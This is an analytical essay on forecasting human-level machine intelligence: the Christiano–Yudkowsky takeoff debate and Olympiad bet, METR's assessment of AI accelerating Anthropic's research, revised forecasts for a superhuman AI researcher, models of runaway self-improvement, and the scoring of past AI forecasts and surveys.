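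The cases also concern what experts believed, while Christiano's argument concerns output, which statisticians can measure even if nobody understands its cause. The essay's predictions have also held up only partly. Yudkowsky expected that it might not become acceptable to say AGI was ten years away until the signs were blatant and the end was very near. Forecasters now publicly give much shorter estimates for related milestones, although experts still don't agree.

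### Whether output would show it

Yudkowsky also objects that world output is a poor indicator of approaching machine intelligence. He expected it to stay on trend until the world suddenly ended, because regulation and slow institutions hold back growth more than a lack of good ideas does. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but wait years for permission to sell it. Similarly, a company might still be waiting for approval to sell a truly self-driving car when the technology behind it ends the world.

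Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and data centers, and that it was unlikely that every country would block this. Both points can be true, because regulation probably won't stop a large build-up everywhere but can delay its effect on world output by years. Such a delay matters a great deal when forecasting whether HLMI will arrive within three years.

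The two had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both tended to expect current trends to continue for the next few years and Yudkowsky's view ruled out very little before the end. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. Christiano objected that someone who makes so few predictions can't later claim that events proved him right. Christiano's own view was easier to test, since he thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's scenario. Christiano also said he would have been wrong if AI had transformed the world beyond recognition in 2025.

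Christiano guessed that Codex might quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2022, revenue would reach $160 million in 2026. Todd reports that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. If coding tools account for even 1% of that, they have far exceeded Christiano's guess. He was much too cautious about the pace, but as he expected, AI revenue has climbed over several years instead of appearing all at once.

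### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that would be settled by a fixed date. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems, in which about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano recorded the forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold standard at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher.

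Yudkowsky won in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. Olympiad coordinators graded its answers and gave it 35 points out of 42. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, notes that a research model from OpenAI solved the same five problems and got the same score. Both models failed on the sixth problem, so Christiano's 4% forecast held up better.

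We can score the result by dividing one forecaster's probability for what happened by the other's. Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have favored Christiano by 92 to 84, or only about 10%. One reader thought a doubling was far too much, since neither forecaster had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change your mind very little.

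Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily larger models. He also said the result should count for less because people had invested little in theorem-proving programs, these programs had little economic value, and there was almost no trend to extend. His argument allows jumps under those conditions, so the result is weak evidence against it.

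The forecasts were also about a date, so they are weak evidence on whether progress is smooth. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard with 28 points, although experts had to translate the problems for them and the systems took two to three days. Going from 28 points to 35 in a year is fast progress, but it started from a score that was already at silver level. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that the 2025 problems were a poor test, because the five that AI solved were all significantly easier than the hardest one it had solved in 2024, and the sixth was significantly harder.

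### How far missing growth should lower the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much the lack of economic acceleration should matter:

new odds of early arrival = old odds × (chance of seeing no acceleration if arrival is near ÷ chance of seeing none if it is far off)

Suppose a forecaster, before looking at any growth figures, gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within three years, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that if HLMI were more than three years away, there would still be a 10% chance that growth would have sped up by now, and so a 90% chance that it would not have.

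Suppose we start with a 30% probability that arrival is near, and a build-up would be visible by now with 10% probability even if it were not. If a near arrival would have caused a visible build-up with 90% probability, seeing none cuts the odds of a near arrival to a ninth, and the probability falls from 30% to 4.5%. If a near arrival would have caused one with only 40% probability, seeing none cuts the odds by a third, and the probability falls to 22%.

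| Chance of HLMI within three years, before the growth figures | If a build-up would be 90% likely to show by now | If it would be 40% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 7% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 70% | 21% | 61% |

Someone who gives the 90% and 40% figures an even chance of being right ends up with a 14% chance of HLMI within three years. If HLMI does arrive in that time despite the missing growth, there is an 86% chance that the 40% figure was right. Seeing less acceleration therefore makes an early arrival less likely, but it also makes it more likely that any early arrival will come with little economic warning.

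For someone who believes the 40% figure, an acceleration would be more informative than its absence. It would raise their estimate from 30% to 63%, while its absence would lower it only to 22%.

Forecasters should be careful not to count the same evidence twice. A probability based on METR's time horizons doesn't yet take growth into account, but one based on a general sense of how the world looks probably does. Another quarter of normal growth also adds little evidence if the forecaster already expected it.

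### Fast benchmarks and ordinary growth in 2026

By late 2026, progress on many benchmarks had beaten most forecasts, but Todd writes that AI hasn't had large effects on GDP or employment. The writer Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and thinks this makes the lack of disruption even more puzzling, since such capable machines might be expected to raise growth and eliminate jobs.

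One answer is that AI is a "normal technology", which will take decades to change the economy, as electricity did. Companies have to reorganize their work around it, and they keep finding tasks that still need people. If so, there is no puzzle, and better models won't bring explosive growth any time soon.

The other answer is that deployment lags behind ability, and that growth will follow. Even a short delay could explain the current figures. METR's 50% time horizon for the best models was only about two hours in the summer of 2025, and it didn't reach 12 hours until early 2026. A company that took a year to adopt a new model would still be using one with a horizon of about two hours. The growth figures for 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what the newest models could do for the economy.

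AI revenue is also still small. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1% of it. In 2021, Christiano thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by drawing on money that companies already spent on developing technology, without necessarily speeding up economic growth. If the $100 billion grew fivefold every year and all of it counted as new output, it would add about a third of a percentage point to world growth in the first year, less than two points in the second and about eight in the third. Even if AI grew this fast, the effect on world growth might not be obvious until 2028 or 2029.

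If HLMI will arrive within three years, then, a 40% chance that a build-up would already be visible seems more realistic than 90%, and the absence of unusual growth should lower a 30% forecast only to about 22%. If HLMI will arrive within one year, 90% seems about right, because even the 20%-of-jobs stage in Davidson's model would already be about two years in the past, and it is hard to believe that growth and employment would still look normal.

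These figures don't account for the possibility that the models are worse at real work than at tests. Slow adoption alone wouldn't delay HLMI, but if growth is missing because AI still fails too often at ordinary tasks, HLMI is further away than the benchmarks suggest. Forecasters can learn more about which explanation is right from lightly regulated work such as programming, where employers can adopt whatever saves them money. AI companies have the shortest adoption delay, since they can use a new model in their own research before selling it.

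## AI speeding up its own research as a sign of timing

If an AI company's newest model speeds up the company's own research, the next model will arrive sooner, and forecasts that extend an older trend will predict dates that are too late. In November 2026, METR reported that this was probably happening at Anthropic, and several forecasters shortened their timelines by years.

### Why an older trend can run too slow

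Suppose a company's researchers raised its score on some index by 10 points a year for two years, and AI help then doubled the pace to 20 points a year. A straight line fitted through all three years rises by only about 13 points a year. Reaching a target another 40 points away would take four years at the original pace and two at the new one. If the pace keeps rising and doubles every year, it would take only 15 months.

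A forecaster needs to know how much faster research has become and whether it is still speeding up. A better training method might double the pace once, but if better AI speeds up the research that produces even better AI, the pace can keep rising.

Raising staff productivity also doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same factor, because researchers need computing power for their experiments and AI help doesn't automatically give them more of it. Suppose progress rises with the square root of research labor when computing power is fixed. Making everyone 1.7 times as productive would then speed up progress only 1.3-fold, and a 1.7-fold speed-up would require staff to be 2.9 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues stress that a given acceleration of overall progress matters much more than the same gain in productivity.

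### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it had in the previous two. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't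 yet released.

METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end, so AI's contribution could be modest or very large.

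Anthropic's researchers still mostly used AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, so it wasn't confident in this finding.

METR had not expected this result. It explains in its report that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These expectations make it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

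### Why the staff polls count for little

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company.

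People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a METR trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. Afterward, the programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are long outdated, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

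Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey about March 2026, METR (2026) found that people reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. AI can make it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as writing an extra analysis tool, and these count as large time savings even though they add little value. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

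Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the fourfold gain reported in an earlier survey would, if real, justify radically shorter timelines, so Anthropic should say whether it believed the figure. The paper also suggested that outsiders run the surveys and interviews, and METR later did something similar.

Records of finished work are harder to exaggerate than impressions. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that AI coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's total output. Eight times as much code could mean twice the output if, for example, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, output grows by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. But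 Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like an acceleration. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period, when 13 would have been normal, and now rises by 19. Growth is then 1.9 times the company's baseline but only about 1.5 times the normal rate. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals.

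In May, Todd (2026) considered this explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, along with a fluke and a one-time increase in computing power. Todd's revenue data also show how an industry can appear to speed up when no company does. Leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and one with 10% grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 6.6-fold in the third. METR avoided this problem by studying a single company, but that made its estimate more sensitive to catching up.

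Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend on experiments, data and staff. It is harder to reconcile with the 80% share for AI, though Imas and Garicano leave open how much AI contributed.

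The index may also introduce error because it consists mostly of tasks that a computer can check. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from the index that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 87 hours, above the top of METR's wide interval for the model.

AI does much worse when research requires judgment. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results, giving one agent 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they had trouble deciding which ideas deserved more computing power and when to give up on one. The test covered only two papers, and Anthropic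 has since released better models. But if AI is speeding up the parts of research that are easy to specify while people still make the important choices, the speed-up could level off once those parts take almost no time or effort.

METR's estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes underestimated how quickly AI's practical effects grow.

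### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on hidden evidence. It warns that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

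ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a reasonable defense of the redactions, but they leave outsiders least able to check the 80% share, the number that matters most for predicting what happens next.

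Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might like to hear that its research is accelerating. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

### A forecast revised in three months

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. According to Zvi, Lifland's median had been about 2030.

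METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The group calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the group's August model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

Such a surprise should move a forecast less if the hidden evidence behind it may be unreliable. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% on a slow model, under which the speed-up had a 4% chance of happening, and 10% on a fast model, under which it had a 40% chance. If the speed-up is certainly real, the probability of the fast model rises from 10% to 53%. But if METR had a 20% chance of reporting a speed-up this large even when the true one was smaller, the probability rises only to 20%.

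The group used several methods to calculate new dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
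| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extending the uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The method based on research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, so its date of July or September 2027 doesn't require a runaway feedback loop. The two dates differ because one allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. Davidson's model does assume a runaway loop, in which AI improves its own software without more hardware.

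The third row gives a December date if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and a July date if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. Distrusting the reports makes the forecast five months earlier, because AI's contribution must have grown faster to reach today's level if it started lower.

The earliest predicted date, February 2027, moves later if the full model must match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well as a 1.7-fold one in November. The extra condition removes many of the simulated histories that reach 1.7 in November, because their speed-up rose more steeply between those months.

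Like the group's August methods, these aren't independent. Most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either would affect several dates. The group also warned that it had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, though it thought any errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work better than top human experts before 2028. Such an AI would be much closer to HLMI than an automated AI researcher would be, but the forecast leaves out physical work.

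### What the earlier model got wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's settings and its structure. They reached no firm conclusion and called the analysis highly preliminary. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is just short of the Automated Coder.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dated full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A large part of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. If METR is right, that revision was in the wrong direction.

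The cause of the error affects the next forecast. In the typical simulated history that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, which is why the model expects superhuman researchers in February 2027. But the agents that R&D World describes had poor judgment, and very good coding could also produce a speed-up. If the speed-up came from coding, AI is much further from choosing research directions well than the model assumes, and February 2027 is too early.

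### Too large or too late

Zvi has two objections to the revision. Zvi gives the Superhuman AI Researcher slightly less than even odds of arriving in 2027 and worries that some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome, but also thinks many of the updates were months overdue. The documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Zvi's post, already included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5.

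The complaint about lateness seems right about the speed of progress, since moving from 1.7 to 1.9 is a small change when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR added an outside check and an estimate of how much AI had contributed. A forecaster who already believed the company on both points had little reason to move their predicted date by two or three years in November.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam expects very rapid progress but not a sudden explosion. Naam estimated in September that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Other researchers disagree about which side of the threshold AI is on. A common measure, r, compares how much extra research labor speeds up progress with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The loop can run away only if r is above 1. Li and colleagues cite a central estimate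 of 1.39, and another estimate with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

METR's finding is strong evidence that dates based on the 2024–2025 pace are too late, but much weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating, because AI could double the pace of research while r is below 1. In that case, further gains would fade unless companies kept adding people or computing power.

### How early an observer could recognize a runaway loop

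Li and colleagues studied how well an ideal observer could date a runaway loop, or even recognize one. Their mathematical model doesn't forecast AI development. It applies the hyperbolic growth equation to AI software, but replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement raises ability by a fraction h, and the better the AI, the sooner the next one tends to come. They call the date when ability becomes infinite the explosion time.

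The examples start at a pace that, if constant, would double ability every 4.5 months. They use a feedback strength, ε, of 0.39, so doubling ability makes improvements arrive 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as often. If each improvement doubles ability, the average time left until the explosion is 4.22 times the expected wait for the next improvement.

| Expected wait for the next doubling | Average time left | 90% range |
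|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 2.25 months | 9.5 months | 4.8 to 16 months |
| 1.1 months | 4.7 months | 2.4 to 8 months |

The range shrinks in months but stays the same relative to the time left. In every row, the slow end is 3.3 times as far away as the fast end, even though the observer knows exactly how the process works. The uncertainty persists because most of the remaining time usually goes into the next few improvements, and nobody knows when they will come. Someone who needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start while the next doubling is at least 5.6 months away on average, and in this example that point has already passed.

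Li and colleagues also calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a runaway loop from steady growth. The observer knows the starting pace and how strong the feedback would be if it existed, and makes one decision after a fixed number of improvements. If the feedback per improvement is small, the number needed is approximately:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

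Here n is the number of improvements, and ℓ is how much each one raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. The value z depends on the accepted chance of error and is 1.645 for a 5% chance of either mistake. The evidence builds slowly at first because the two kinds of growth start at the same pace. After n improvements, the total evidence is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³, so the number of improvements needed is roughly proportional to ℓ to the power −2/3.

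If each improvement raises ability by 1%, ℓ is 0.39 × ln(1.01), or 0.00388, and ℓ^(−2/3) is 40.5. The other factor is (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3), or 3.19. Multiplying the two shows that the observer needs about 129 improvements, and the exact answer is 130. Improvements start at about 15.5 a month, so 130 would take 8.4 months under steady growth. If the loop is running, they would take 6.6 months, leaving about ten months before the explosion.

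The warning is much shorter when progress comes in large steps.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Real observers have worse information about the improvements themselves. Outsiders see a few model releases a year, each combining many improvements, and this grouping can only hide evidence. An observer may also not know the starting pace, which is the problem with Anthropic's possibly slow baseline. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that not knowing it raises the number of improvements needed by about 59%. If each improvement is 1%, an observer would need about 205 of them, which would take roughly nine months instead of 6.6.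 On the other hand, METR could read internal documents and interview researchers, which the model doesn't account for.

The strength of the feedback is also uncertain, which produces a long tail of late dates. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a distribution for r based on the interval of 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance that the loop can run away. If it can, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Even a forecaster who is sure that the loop will eventually run away can therefore be very unsure of the decade.

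Training and deploying a new model also takes time, and in the smooth version of the equation any fixed delay, however short, keeps ability from ever becoming infinite. Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so AI whose ability had doubled 10 times would reach 20 doublings about half a year later and 40 about half a year after that. HLMI requires only a finite level of ability, so a delay that keeps ability finite might postpone HLMI by only a few months.

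## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Many predictions about AI can now be checked. Most of these were about test scores, contests, company revenue and famous unsolved problems, and hardly any were about HLMI itself. In recent years forecasters have usually underestimated progress, but the best-known early mistakes were overestimates.

### Predictions that came too soon

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years, or by 1985, machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is nearly the definition of HLMI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of this kind and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the same pattern as a cluster around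 "in 25 years or so".

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but that finding came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the data had no column for expertise, and that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person reached their prediction. They agreed with her. The 15-to-25-year pattern didn't depend on this mistake, but it has another weakness, since people who expect AI in a hundred years rarely publish a prediction.

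Polls of whole groups give later dates than Simon, who was famously optimistic. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of the answers that Müller and Bostrom reproduce, 29% gave 20 years or less, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of 123 participants said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

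Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. Their "high-level machine intelligence" was easier to reach than HLMI, since it had to do only "most human professions" as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The 50% date was 27 or 28 years away, close to the suspicious number. That date is still in the future, so it can't be scored yet, and the fact that the technology hadn't arrived by 2022 is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 10% chance.

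### Four surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys, which used almost the same questions each time, are the longest series of comparable forecasts. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports them.

| Survey | Researchers | Even odds of HLMI | Years away | Even odds of full automation of labor |
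|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Researchers' predicted date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier in eight years, mostly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. If they had always predicted HLMI the same number of years away, the date would have moved one year later every year.

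Repeated revisions in the same direction are also a bad sign, because someone who has taken all the evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row toward earlier dates would happen by luck one time in eight. This is only weak evidence that researchers adjust too slowly, but the forecasts for specific milestones in the same surveys also suggest that they do.

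The wording of the question changed researchers' forecasts more than eight years of progress did. Their forecasts put full automation of labor 77 years after HLMI in 2016 and 56 years after it in 2024. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of labor can't become feasible after HLMI. Researchers answered the labor question after several questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

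Alexander suspects in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had never thought about the question and made up an answer on the spot. The 2016 answers about classifying images fit this. When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, respondents said 2020, but when asked for the chance by 2026, they also said 50%.

An analyst who wants one date from these surveys must therefore decide how to handle two incompatible ones. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends merging them, with moderate confidence, and predicts that this will greatly change how people understand the results. Whether to use the median of the individual forecasts also makes a large difference to the numbers, but the paper has very low confidence in its recommendation on this choice. Fitting a more flexible curve to each person's answers makes little difference.

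For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading academic venues, and 10% responded. The big AI companies now publish less in those venues, so the survey probably underrepresents the researchers closest to the newest models.

### Milestones in the same surveys

HLMI hasn't arrived, but the surveys also asked about smaller achievements. In 2023, Alexander checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. Six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and only one fell outside the researchers' 90% range. The researchers had been nearly certain that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, but it hadn't.

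AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, and the answers were far less accurate. Nine milestones came early. None came late, but none could have yet, because the earliest date the 2022 respondents gave for any milestone was 2024. Eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given less than a 10% chance of it. With 32 milestones, well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such surprises at most.

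AI had already reached some of the milestones in the 2022 survey when it went out. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months later, which they had expected to take between four and ten years. There was also almost no correlation between the tasks they expected AI to achieve first and the ones it did achieve first.

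Alexander's explanation is that people give a number of years to express how hard a task sounds, so they always place a medium-hard task five to ten years away. That happened to be about right in 2016 but not in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if forecasters had kept the milestone the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept the same date.

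Even the 2016 survey's good score looks worse now. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, a forecast that could not yet be scored in 2023. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the forecast was 40 years too late. The respondents' record had looked balanced partly because it was too early to score their forecasts for the hardest tasks.

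The most striking miss was on the hardest problems in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take 27 years, or until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast was about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after that survey.

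The 2054 date also fits badly with the same survey's 2042 date for HLMI. Machines that do every task better than people would have to be better mathematicians than any human, so it is odd to expect them to take another 12 years to solve a famous problem. Both dates could still be right, because human mathematicians might not have solved one by then either. But probably few respondents had compared the two answers.

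### The contests of 2021 and 2022

Forecasting contests set dates for checking the answers and attract people who have thought about the question. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran one with skilled forecasters from the company Hypermind. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, gives the results for two benchmarks.

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The best score was 44% at the time of the forecast. The forecasters expected 57% by June 2022, and the result was 68%. MATH is a set of high school contest problems on which computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%. The best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out. The forecasters expected 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

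Progress on the MATH benchmark was nearly four times what forecasters expected, measured by the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Ability rises linearly with this measure in the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters expected scores to rise from 7% to 13%, a gain of about 0.7, but they rose to 50%, a gain of 2.6. The low forecast was partly excusable, because "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that bigger models alone wouldn't be enough.

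Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters did. In mid-2022 he made forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He seems to have learned a good deal from his earlier miss, at least about forecasting the same two tests a year ahead.

According to Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people over four months in 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI. The institute rewarded them for persuading each other as well as for being right.

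The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached gold in July 2025. Christiano had given 8%, about the same as the experts, and Yudkowsky had given 16%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

Both groups also predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had already cost more than $100 million, according to the company's chief executive. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who looked up the details found that the superforecasters raised their estimates only a little after the discussion, while the experts, who had started much higher, were persuaded to lower theirs and became less accurate. Another reader suspected groupthink, since people who know that superforecasters are usually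 right may defer to them.

Skilled forecasters can still be useful on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives more weight to people with good records. On average, the site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule, a simple formula, by 1.25 points across all questions. They also clearly beat it on the 56 questions about AI, but by 0.88 points, which is about 30% less.

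### The 2025 survey

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 forecasts. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. As a group, they expected it much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

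| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
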